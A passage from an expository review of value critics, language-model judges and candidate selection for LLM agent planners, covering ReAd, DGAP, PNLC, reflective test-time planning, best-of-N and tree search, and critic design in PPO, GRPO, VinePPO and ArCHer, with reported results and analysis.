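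Zhang and colleagues also tested ReAd without rewriting. The planner still had scores in its prompt, but the robots carried out its first proposal however the critic scored it. On the hardest sweeping task, both ReAd-S and ReAd-J succeeded in 6 runs out of 10, down from 8 with rewriting. The success rates of 0.8 and 0.6 had standard errors of 0.13 and 0.16, so their ranges overlap. Even pooling the two versions gives 16 successes in 20 with rewriting and 12 in 20 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Rewriting probably helps, since it stops some bad steps before they happen, but this experiment is too small to show how much.

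These tests also don't separate the effect of rejecting a step from the effect of showing the planner its score. A system could reject low-scoring steps and ask the planner for a different step without showing it any numbers. If that worked equally well, the critic would be useful for filtering out bad steps, and the planner would not need to interpret advantages.

### DGAP's whole-number scores

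DGAP uses a similar loop, but its score measures how closely an action resembles an expert's. The planner receives a list of every action taken so far with its score, along with instructions to find how the two are related and to keep choosing high-scoring actions. Qian and colleagues round the scores to whole numbers because they expect language models to handle integers better than decimals.

The paper describes two ways to handle a low score. In the main text, the planner rewrites an action until its score passes a threshold of 5 or 6. In the appendix, an action that scores below 4 triggers a search, in which the discriminator scores the valid actions and the system carries out the best one. The search can find an action that the planner never proposed, which rewriting can't guarantee. But the search also means that the discriminator chooses the action instead of the planner, so if the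 experiments used it, the results are partly due to the discriminator's choices.

The main test was ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator with 30 types of science task, such as boiling a substance or growing a plant. The strongest competitor was SwiftSage, which combines a small model that imitates demonstrations with a large language model that reasons about harder decisions. These are average scores out of 100:

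| Length of task | SwiftSage, GPT-4 | DGAP, GPT-4 | SwiftSage, Llama3-70B | DGAP, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (about 12 expert steps) | 92.2 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Medium (about 29) | 77.8 | 81.8 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Long (about 94) | 83.0 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 78.5 |
| All | 84.7 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 83.0 |

With GPT-4, DGAP's overall gain of 1.2 points is too small to mean much. DGAP lost 30 points on one type of task, identifying the life stages of an animal, and that alone moves the overall average by one point. With Llama3-70B the gain is larger, and nearly all of it comes from long tasks. Step-by-step scores should help most on these tasks because an early mistake can affect more of the later steps. The weaker Llama3-70B also had more room to improve, since SwiftSage with GPT-4 already did well on long tasks. Qian and colleagues report that DGAP needed about half as many demonstrations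 as SwiftSage, an advantage even where the scores are close.

DGAP with GPT-4 was tested on three groups of household tasks in VirtualHome and completed more than the best competitor in each: 88.0% against 82.3% on familiar tasks, 62.7% against 53.3% on tasks in new homes, and 72.2% against 52.3% on new tasks. The 20-point gain on new tasks is its clearest result. In new homes and on new tasks, a larger share of Tree Planner's plans could run (90.3% against DGAP's 73.7% on new tasks), but fewer achieved the goal.

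These figures rely on exact object states from the simulator. When a small vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, supplied the states instead, success on new tasks fell to 41.2%, below all three competitors' results. The researchers also changed how many actions the system planned at once in this test, so perception errors may not explain the whole drop. Still, a discriminator that scores actions in text can do little to correct a plan based on the wrong object states.

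### A number or a description

ReAd and DGAP give the planner a number and leave it to work out what went wrong. PNLC adds a description of what might happen next. The system evaluates each thought, or statement of strategy, in three stages:

1. A language model imagines two good and two bad outcomes that could follow.
2. The critic estimates how likely each outcome is, given the situation and the thought.
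3. The planner gets the outcomes with their estimates and decides whether the thought will succeed. If it expects failure, it writes down a possible reason and a new thought that avoids the problem.

In the charity conversation, the planner's first plan was to describe the organisation's achievements. The critic rated the donor much more likely to remain unconvinced than to become interested, so the planner switched to answering the donor's doubts with financial reports and third-party endorsements. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, its first plan was to accuse another player of being evil. The critic estimated a 0.08 probability that this player would agree to change the team and a 0.26 probability of a later assassination. The planner dropped the accusation, which might have revealed that it knew who the evil players were.

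Unlike ReAd's critic, PNLC's can't block a step. PNLC has no threshold that a step must meet, and the planner may keep its original thought whatever the critic's estimates are. Hong and colleagues found that one round of revision was enough for good results. With only one round, the system acts on the new thought without checking whether the critic rates it higher than the old one, so the filtering guarantee doesn't apply, even with a perfect critic.

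To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. In one version, the critic gave a single number, the estimated chance of completing the task, and the planner revised its thought in response. In another, the planner wrote five thoughts and picked one of them itself, without rewriting. Each result comes from 100 runs:

| Version | WebShop success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
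|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no critic | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Single number | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Choice among five thoughts | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| Full PNLC | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

The gap between 48% and 27% in WebShop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A single number barely helped the planner. ReAd's planner did well with numbers, but ReAd uses them differently.

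In ReAd, a low score stops the robots from acting, so it has an effect even if the planner can't interpret it. In PNLC's single-number version, the score matters only if the planner uses it well. ReAd's robots also have a short list of possible actions, so trying another one is a reasonable response to a bad score. PNLC's planner can change a strategy for persuading someone in far more ways, and the number doesn't indicate which to try.

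Another difference is that ReAd's score is an advantage, which compares a step with a baseline. PNLC's single number is closer to a Q value, which doesn't show by itself whether a step is good. For example, a thought with a 30% chance of winning Avalon might look poor, but the agents that supplied the training data won only 21.4% of their games. PNLC would be a fairer test of numerical feedback if it showed an advantage, or the average chance of winning beside its estimate.

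It is also unclear how much of PNLC's gain comes from the critic. Unlike the single-number version, the full version includes several imagined outcomes as well as the critic's estimates for them. Descriptions of how a plan could fail may help a planner even without probabilities. Showing the planner the outcomes with no estimates, or with random ones, would settle this, but neither ablation does so. The question matters because the critic's training data may have left it poor at estimating unlikely outcomes.

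Comparisons with other systems also need care, because not all of them use the same base model. ReAct, Reflexion and a tree-search method called LATS used GPT-4, as PNLC did. LATS with 30 simulations per decision reached 44% in WebShop, close to PNLC's 48%, so PNLC's main advantage in that task is speed. Agent Q, a web agent that combines search with training, matched PNLC's 48% using the much weaker Mixtral-7B, but took 46 seconds per decision, compared with 5 for PNLC. ArCHer, which trains the agent by reinforcement learning, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and reached 32%. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the mixture of base models as a limitation. Because of it, PNLC's result against ArCHer is weak evidence on whether advising a planner works better than training one.

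### Values written in words

PNLC's critic still produces numbers, accompanied by text, but the value itself can also be text. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a language value function, which describes in words how well a policy is likely to do from a given state instead of estimating a return. For a robot that has just picked up a sponge, the value might be, "The robot is ready to wipe the floor, but it sometimes puts the sponge away first." A planner can use this description to identify what to avoid, which it couldn't do with a value of 0.8 alone.

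An ordinary value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The language version has the same structure:

$$V^L(s_t) = G_1\left(\left\{G_2\left(d(a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}),\, V^L(s_{t+1})\right)\right\}\right).$$

Here $d$ describes what happened after a step. $G_2$ replaces addition and combines $d$ with the evaluation of the next state. $G_1$ replaces averaging and merges the results from several possible steps and outcomes. In the spill example, $d$ might be "the robot opened the cupboard and found a sponge". $G_2$ would combine this with the evaluation of holding a sponge, and $G_1$ would merge the result with that of another attempt in which the cupboard was empty.

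A second paper with the same title, *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024), turns these definitions into a training procedure. A language policy attempts the tasks, and a language model serves as $G_1$ and $G_2$. This model can summarise several complete attempts, as in Monte Carlo estimation, or combine one step with the evaluation of the next state, as in temporal-difference learning. A value model then learns to write such evaluations. To improve the policy, a language model compares the evaluations of the available actions and writes a better choice with reasons, and the policy model trains on the result.

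Such a value function lies between a critic and a language-model judge. Unlike an ordinary judge's opinion, its summary is based on what happened, but it may not weight the outcomes correctly. If a step succeeded in three of ten attempts, the average return is 0.3, but a language model that reads those attempts may give too much weight to a vivid failure or describe the step as "promising". Written summaries also can't be used to calculate advantages, which requires subtracting one value from another. A practical system will therefore probably need numbers as well, at least to choose between two steps that both sound reasonable.

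### Correcting the evaluations after acting

An evaluation written before a step is taken can be wrong, whether it is in words or numbers. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from PNLC's, introduces Reflective Test-Time Planning, a method that corrects its evaluations as it works. It uses three copies of one vision-language model: a planner, an internal evaluator that judges steps in advance, and an external evaluator that judges them afterwards.

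The planner writes several candidates for each step. The internal evaluator comments on each one and scores it from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the candidate with the highest score. The external evaluator then compares the situation before and after the step and writes its own comment and score. Its comment goes into the planner's next prompt.

A step can look successful but cause trouble later, as when a robot puts a small object in the only compartment big enough for a larger one. The system therefore reviews its earlier steps from time to time, for example when the robot leaves a room or keeps failing. The external evaluator rescores each step based on what has happened since. Placing the small object there might have scored 90 at first and 20 in hindsight.

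The system then trains two of its models on the spot, in the middle of the task. The internal evaluator learns to predict the comments written in hindsight. The planner's weights change according to the hindsight score $s$, which the system converts to a reward between −1 and 1:

$$r = \frac{2s}{100} - 1, \qquad L = -r \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt from which the planner proposed step $a$. A step with a score of 80 gets a reward of 0.6 and becomes more likely. One with a score of 20 gets −0.6 and becomes less likely. The dividing line is a score of 50, however well the planner usually does. An advantage would use the planner's own average instead. If every step scores between 60 and 70, this rule reinforces all of them, including the worst.

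The scores come from a language model's judgement, so they are not strictly estimates of return, but they do take later consequences into account.

The researchers tested the system on simulated household tasks across several rooms, such as fitting objects into limited space or choosing the most suitable item. It completed 33.7% of them on average. None of the six comparison systems did better than 11.2%, and they included Reflexion as well as conventional reinforcement learning. These are the results with parts of the system removed:

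| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 33.7% |
| No training of the planner | 22.2% |
| No training of the internal evaluator | 12.2% |
| No reflection or training after acting | 12.5% |
| No choice among scored candidates | 11.5% |
| Neither choice nor later reflection | 10.4% |

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate raised success only from 10.4% to 12.5% when the evaluator was not trained on the results. Training the evaluator mattered more than training the planner. The system completed 22.2% of tasks when only the evaluator was corrected, and 12.2% when only the planner was. To give good advice, the evaluator evidently had to be trained on what happens in the particular home.

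Hindsight was also important. When the system learned instead from the immediate evaluation after every step, its success rate was only 15.6%, and the extra training took about four times as much computation. Like an immediate reward, an immediate evaluation leaves out the later consequences that matter most in long tasks.

The method also helped a physical robot arm place objects in a cupboard. Without fine-tuning on the real setup, the arm fitted 40.6% of the objects into some compartment, compared with 13.1% when the system didn't compare candidates or reflect afterwards. Only 13.4% of the objects ended up in the right compartment, compared with 4.5% without those steps.

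None of these ablations replaces the written comments with bare scores. Hong, Huang and colleagues argue that explanations of why something failed provide lessons that carry over to later decisions. This is plausible, but the gains could also come from the hindsight scores and the repeated training. Conventional reinforcement learning with PPO, which uses only numerical feedback, completed 3.5% of the household tasks, but this is a weak comparison because PPO normally learns over many episodes rather than within one.

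The results were sensitive to how much initial training the models had. All three copies were first trained on examples that GPT-5 had generated and a simulator had checked. One pass through these examples gave the 33.7% result, but two passes lowered it to 20.7% and three to 16.1%. Half as many examples gave 18.7%, and twice as many gave 24.5%. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting, which makes the later training unstable. Someone who applied the method to a new robot would have to find the right amount of initial training again, and might see a much smaller gain until then.

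## When is it better to choose among several candidate steps?

Rewriting a step works well only if the planner can use the feedback to improve it. Choosing among several candidates is easier for the planner, which has to propose a good step only some of the time, as long as a critic or a language-model judge can pick that step out.

### Three procedures

In best-of-N selection at each step, the planner generates N candidate steps from the same history. A selector, which may be a critic or a judge, picks one. The system runs that step and discards the others, and the planner then generates N new candidates from the resulting state.

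In best-of-N selection over whole attempts, the planner carries out the entire task N times, each time from scratch. The selector then compares the finished attempts and keeps one.

Tree search can guide a planner during a task as well as label training data beforehand. It runs several candidate steps from the same state, follows the one whose result has the highest estimated value, and goes back to try another if that branch goes badly.

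| Procedure | Environment it needs | What actually runs | What the selector compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N at each step | One, moving forward only | One candidate per step | Proposed steps |
| Best-of-N over attempts | N fresh copies | N complete attempts | Finished attempts |
| Tree search | One that the system can save and restore | Several candidates from the same state | States that the steps led to |

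Selecting at each step has an advantage over selecting among complete plans in long tasks, where small errors add up. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the planner gets each one right with probability 0.8, and one mistake ruins the plan. A single attempt succeeds with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. A perfect selector that picks the best of five complete attempts raises this to $1 - (1 - 0.107)^5 \approx 0.43$. A step-level selector achieves the same result if it raises the chance of a correct step from 0.8 to 0.92, so it can make many mistakes. In a two-step plan, the best of five attempts succeeds 99.4% of the time, and a step-level selector would have to be almost perfect to match it. Real planners can often recover from a mistake, so the difference is usually smaller.

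Selection can only choose among the steps that the planner proposes. If the planner proposes a step with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among $N$ independent candidates is $1 - (1-p)^N$. With eight candidates, this chance is 94% for a step with $p = 0.3$ and 8% for one with $p = 0.01$.

### Why tree search needs a way back

Tree search was standard in game-playing programs long before language models. AlphaGo, a Go program from 2016, combined it with a learned value function. Zhai and colleagues describe two systems that brought the idea to language-model planners by 2024. LATS used Monte Carlo tree search, with a language model estimating the values. The other system worked on realistic websites and used best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring state found so far. Zhai and colleagues object that such searches use many tokens and assume that the environment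 can return to an earlier state.

A Go program can set up any position, but a web agent may be unable to cancel an order it has placed. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) describes the same problem for agents that fix bugs. These agents usually work in Docker containers, which isolate a program and its files from the rest of the computer. Tools for saving a running container exist, but they don't reliably restore shared memory or background processes.

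The agent could instead rerun all its earlier commands in a fresh container. This is slow if the commands include compiling or testing a large program, and the result may differ because some commands depend on timing or outside systems. The researchers therefore used only the two forms of best-of-N selection.

Searching in advance avoids the problem. Zhai et al. and QLASS searched in simulators to label their training data, while Text2Motion searched among predicted states.

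### What trained critics add

Zhai and colleagues had each planner propose five candidates per step and ran the one that their critic scored highest. These are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, for 100 test tasks in each environment:

| Planner | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with critic | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
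| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Although the critic learned only from Phi-3-mini's attempts, it also helped much stronger planners. Some of the gains are small given that there were only 100 tasks, but all eight comparisons showed a gain. Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. Phi-3-mini's reward in WebShop was 0.50 with three candidates, 0.61 with five and 0.63 with seven.

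The researchers also let Phi-3-mini make five complete attempts and kept the one with the highest true reward. No selector could have chosen better among those five, but this method scored only 0.50 in WebShop, compared with 0.61 from choosing steps. The critic must therefore have led the planner to attempts that the planner rarely produced by itself. In HotPotQA, which has shorter tasks, the two methods were about equal, at 0.34 and 0.35.

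QLASS made a similar comparison with six attempts, again chosen by their true reward, and gave both methods the same search budget. Lin and colleagues report these average scores out of 100 for their fine-tuned Llama-2-7B planner:

| Tasks | Planner alone | Best of six attempts | QLASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Science experiments, unfamiliar cases | 53.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
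| Household tasks, unfamiliar cases | 67.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

The gains are larger in the science and household tasks, where expert attempts averaged 14 and 10 steps, than in WebShop, where they averaged five. This fits the arithmetic for long plans. In one household task, the planner had to cool a lettuce and put it on a countertop. Without the critic, it did so and then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. With the critic, "close fridge" scored only 0.10 at the key step, far below "cool lettuce with fridge".

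Zainullina and colleagues tested critics on a harder kind of work, fixing reported problems in real software. Their main planner was a version of Qwen2.5-72B fine-tuned on its own successful attempts. The critic, based on Llama-3.1-70B, learned from 80,000 successful and failed attempts by successive versions of that planner. Its prompt named the version, so it could learn a different value for each. These are the shares of 50 problems solved:

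| Method | Qwen-based planner | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Choice among four candidates at each step | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Choice among five attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, with ten attempts | 44.1% | not tested |

The two forms of selection worked well together, with step selection improving each attempt and selection among attempts removing some that still went wrong. Step selection also solved some problems that the planner alone had consistently failed to solve. The GPT-4o results are notable because the critic had no training data from that model. With eight candidates per step and 15 attempts, the Qwen-based system solved 40.8% of the full benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, then the best result for a system with open weights.

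In experiments, the agent worked less carefully when the critic had a lower discount factor, γ. Its attempts were shorter, and it was more likely to skip a test or fail to reproduce the bug. Testing and reproducing the bug delay the reward, so a critic that discounts heavily scores these steps too low.

### A stronger language model as the selector

Training on 80,000 attempts is expensive, so Bhandari and colleagues tried a selector with no special training. At each step, a language model read the task, the history and all the candidates, then picked the one most likely to make real progress. The planners were Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B, and the selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which are more capable than the planners. Each combination made four attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent solves by typing commands.

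Averaged over the two selectors, Qwen3.6's pass rate rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. K2-Horizon's rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four and 76.7% with eight. K2-Horizon's small drop between four and eight could easily be chance.

Extra candidates seem to have helped only when the selector could make use of them, which the averages don't show. With Kimi-K3 as the selector, Qwen3.6's pass rate rose from 53% with four candidates to 58% with eight. With DeepSeek, it stayed at about 52% regardless of the number of candidates.

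Attempts also took 40% to 50% fewer steps. Compared with a random choice from the same candidates, the selectors more often picked commands that edited a file or ran a test, and less often picked ones that only read files. They also more often picked steps that chained several commands, so part of the reduction came from fitting more work into each step.

The two planners improved in different ways. K2-Horizon ran out of context, the amount of text it can process, in 4.2% of attempts on its own, but in only 0.1% with eight candidates. In one task, which was to write a C program that copied the behaviour of an existing one, it never produced the required file in four unaided attempts. In an attempt with Kimi-K3, most candidates at step 47 would have continued to analyse the existing program, but the selector picked one that started writing the new program, and the attempt passed. Qwen3.6 improved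 mainly by submitting fewer wrong answers, which fell from 44.9% of attempts to 34.6%.

A version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also reviewed 360 attempts at harder tasks for bad habits. It found that Qwen3.6 got stuck in loops in 42% of attempts on its own and in 24% when a selector chose among eight candidates. Qwen3.6 retried a failed step without diagnosing the problem in 44% of attempts on its own and in 22% with a selector. Because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the selectors, the reviewer may have favoured the same behaviour. A separate count based on fixed rules confirmed that the selectors avoided repeated commands for Qwen3.6, but the effect for K2-Horizon was not statistically significant.

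Selecting for visible progress can also favor a less valuable step and lead to failure. One task asked for a report on conflicts between three data sources, labelled "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Qwen3.6 passed it in all four unaided attempts. In an attempt with selection, Kimi-K3 chose a script that used the labels "a", "b" and "c" because that candidate would write and run the script in one step. Five other candidates used the correct labels but didn't run the script. The agent later checked the report against the same incorrect labels, the check passed, and Kimi-K3 picked the candidate that submitted the wrong answer.

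A more basic reason for caution about these gains is that Kimi-K3 passes about 88% of the same benchmark when it does the work itself, more than either planner achieved with its help. It also wrote about 98,000 tokens per attempt to choose among eight candidates from Qwen3.6, which needed only 50,000 for an entire attempt on its own. Someone with access to Kimi-K3 would usually do better to make it the planner. The experiment is more useful as evidence that weaker planners often propose good steps and then fail to take them.

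### Trained critic or language-model judge?

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, studied the same idea independently and varied the quality of the judge. Their planner was TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal tasks. It served as its own judge in some tests, while in others the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model. These are average pass rates on TerminalBench-Lite, where the planner alone passed 50.0%:

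| Judge | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, comparing all candidates at once | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing them in pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, in pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing all candidates at once | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The same planner produced the candidates in every row, so the 68.0% shows how much the weaker judges missed. Comparing candidates in pairs made the task easier for TMAX-9B, but eight candidates require 28 comparisons, and the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 600 when it considered all the candidates together.

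The trained judge learned from 117,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol, drawn from 732 attempts. Its top choice matched GPT-5.6 Sol's in 58% of situations, up from 39% before training. Another language model reviewed the remaining disagreements. About two-thirds of those it considered clear mistakes concerned what a command meant or whether it would work in the current environment, so a judge can have the same grounding problem as the planner.

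None of these judges learned from returns, and neither Kang and colleagues nor Bhandari and colleagues tested a trained critic on the same tasks, so the available comparison is indirect. Zainullina and colleagues' critic was about the same size as their main planner and raised the planner's success rate by nearly ten points with four candidates. TMAX-9B gained at most about four points with four candidates when it judged its own proposals without further training. Zhai and colleagues' critic was smaller than any of the planners it helped. Training on the outcomes of similar steps can apparently make up for a critic's lack of general ability, at least in a familiar type of task.

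A judge has the advantage when there are no such records, because it can assess a new kind of task immediately. It may also recognise a good step that no recorded attempt contains. A critic is better suited to a system that will do the same kind of work many times, because it can score a step without writing out its reasoning. Judges may not always need to write out their reasoning either. TMAX-9B chose better when it gave only its preference, but the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions chose worse.

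### Choosing or rewriting

A planner that selects among N candidates writes all N at every step, whether the step is easy or hard. A system that rewrites only rejected steps can write far fewer proposals. If 80% of proposals pass the critic, independently of one another, it needs 1.25 proposals per step on average. Selection can still be faster, because the planner can write all the candidates at the same time, while each rewrite has to wait for feedback on the previous proposal.

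In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the planner and selector together wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the planner alone. Shorter attempts limited the increase. With eight candidates and Kimi-K3 as the selector, K2-Horizon wrote only 4.6 times as many tokens as before. These figures exclude the text the models read, including the full history given to the selector at every step. Zainullina and colleagues point out that reading usually accounts for most of an agent's cost. Sampling extra candidates from the same history need not add much to the planner's reading cost, but each whole attempt builds its own history. Kang and colleagues' trained judge matched the best of five whole attempts, at 57.1%, for about a third of the estimated token cost.

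Trained selectors vary widely in how much data they need. For HotPotQA, Zhai and colleagues got a clear improvement from fewer than 400 pairs of steps, drawn from about 250 questions. ReAd's critic for rewriting needed at most 1,400 attempts for a robot-arm task, while Zainullina and colleagues used 80,000 for software repair, where the problems are more varied. The amount of data depends more on the range of situations the critic has to score than on whether it is used for selecting or rewriting.

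With rewriting, the system needs additional data to learn when feedback helps. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar method, in which a message after one step guides the steps that follow. They inserted four kinds of feedback message at every step except the last in 1,864 attempts and ran the agent to the end each time, producing about 82,000 new endings.

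Feedback can spoil an attempt that was going well. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, adding a feedback message at a random step of a successful attempt lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one planner and 0.32 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict how much a message would change the final score and used it to intervene at most once per attempt. This improved the average result in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Choosing among candidate steps can also do harm, as the mislabelled report shows, but it doesn't add a possibly misleading message to the planner's prompt.

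For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment, selecting or rewriting a step is safer than running several attempts, because both methods reject a bad command before it runs. If each attempt has a 5% chance of deleting an important file, five attempts have a 23% chance of deleting it at least once. Running each attempt on a separate copy of the files would prevent this, but an agent on someone's own computer may not have such copies, and they don't protect anything outside the computer. Tree search has the same problem, because it runs candidates that it may later abandon.

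A system that always runs the highest-scoring candidate step will run a harmful one if every candidate is harmful, for example if they would all delete a file that should be kept. To avoid this, the system can reject the best candidate when its score is too low and ask the planner to rewrite the step. This requires a score with a meaningful threshold, such as an advantage. A critic that only ranks candidates doesn't provide such a score.

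## What changes when the value signal trains the planner?

A planner that needs a critic to reject "use the vacuum" will probably propose the vacuum again at the next spill. If training changes the planner's weights so that it stops proposing the vacuum, it can run without a critic.

### How an advantage changes the weights

Most of the methods below use a policy gradient. If $\theta$ stands for the planner's weights and $J$ for its expected return, the direction that raises $J$ fastest is

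$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that makes step $a_t$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative advantage moves them the opposite way.

In the spill example, suppose the planner has one adjustable number per step and converts the three numbers into probabilities with a softmax, as a language model does for tokens. The gradient for each number is the step's probability times its advantage, which is −0.125 for the vacuum, +0.135 for the sponge and −0.010 for the table. Adding these gradients to the numbers changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the expected value rises from 0.35 to 0.385. In a real language model, the same weights also affect the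 steps it proposes in other kitchens, so one update can help or harm many other choices.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm with a critic, limits the size of each update. If the limit is 20%, PPO stops raising the sponge's probability once it has gone from 0.30 to 0.36. This keeps the new planner close to the one that produced the data.

The effect of a critic's mistakes depends on how the system computes the advantage. It can subtract the critic's value for the current state from the return that followed. An error in that value makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias their average direction, because it shifts the advantage of every action in that state by the same amount. The system can instead use $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is less noisy, but an error in the next state's value, $V(s')$, then biases the updates. PPO usually blends the two methods.

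### One reward after thirty steps

Suppose a task takes 30 steps and gives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. Only the choice at step 12 affects the chance of success. The planner makes the better choice half the time. It succeeds in 60% of attempts after the better choice and 40% after the worse one. The better choice therefore has an advantage of +0.1 and the worse choice −0.1, while every other step has an advantage of 0.

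A method that uses only the final result and the average success rate gives every step +0.5 in a successful attempt and −0.5 in a failed one. Over many attempts, the better choice at step 12 averages +0.1, but it takes about 100 attempts with that choice before the average is two standard errors above zero. In each attempt, the other 29 steps get random scores five times as large as the real effect. An accurate critic would give step 12 the right score every time and give the other steps zero. Working out which steps deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment.

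Real tasks can be similarly uneven. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that most steps in a language model's solutions to maths problems had little or no effect on the chance of a correct answer.

### Values for steps instead of tokens

A critic could assign a value to every token. If each of the 30 steps takes 64 tokens, the reward comes after 1,920 actions, and temporal-difference learning has to pass it back through all of them. Most of those values describe half-written commands that have not yet affected the environment.

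*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette et al., 2024) therefore uses two levels. A critic learns the value of each complete step, and a policy gradient trains the planner to write the tokens of steps with a high advantage. The paper's worst-case bound on the squared error in the advantages is larger for a token-level critic than for a step-level critic by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6. In practice, one token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task, while copying the best attempts took less than a day.

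Learning at the level of steps also made it practical to reuse old attempts. A record of a state, a step, a reward and the next state stays true however the planner changes. ArCHer fits Q to these records and fits V to the average Q of steps that the current planner writes:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[Q(s,a)\right].$$

PPO discards its attempts after each round of updates. In a game of Twenty Questions, with GPT-2 as the planner, PPO needed more than 100,000 attempts to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from step-level values and how much from reusing data.

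### The case against learned critics

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also from 2024, has no critic. The planner attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward compared with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If three of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives every step in those three a signal of about +1.3 and every step in the other five about −0.8. If all eight fail, no step gets any signal. GRPO does not single out step 12, but it is simple and saves a lot of memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed to train a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 GB.

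GRPO often performed as well as PPO, which is surprising if credit assignment matters. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that this happened because PPO's critic was too inaccurate to assign credit. They estimated the true value of many partial solutions by having the model finish each one 256 times. By these estimates, the critic was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training.

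The same critics did well on a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in returns. A critic can predict returns well by recognising which problems are hard, but this doesn't help it rank the five next steps, which all belong to the same problem.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces PPO's critic with fresh continuations. From each intermediate state, the current model finishes the solution nine times, and VinePPO uses the average result as V. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But the updates were so much better that VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO needed with the larger model and one-third with the smaller.

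This works well for maths because returning to an earlier state only means giving the model the same text again, but an agent's environment may be impossible to restore, as with the software containers described earlier. The computation required also grows quickly with the length of the task. Running nine continuations from every state in a 30-step attempt would take about 4,200 extra steps.

### Critics that reason before they score

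Several papers from 2026 try to repair the critic instead. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual design is at fault because a conventional critic outputs a number after a single pass through the network, and some value functions provably require more sequential computation than that. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that ordinary tasks require more than a single pass.

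Their experiment is better evidence. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would solve maths problems from partial solutions. Conventional critics were about equally inaccurate at every size. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 had smaller errors at every size, and the errors shrank as the critics grew. Given eight candidate steps, a reasoning critic picked the best one 33% of the time and a conventional critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

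The reasoning critic also learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is $1-(r-\hat{v})^2$, where $\hat{v}$ is its score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $r$ is the result of the attempt. This penalises squared error, as in the training of earlier critics, so the critic's average reward is highest when the score in its written judgement equals the expected return.

The researchers then used the critic to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, and tested the result on six maths benchmarks. Average accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for PPO with a conventional critic and 50.2% for GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from two benchmarks. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. The study did not test agents. Their longer tasks might benefit more from better credit assignment, but the critic would also have to process much longer histories.

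### A critic that predicts success

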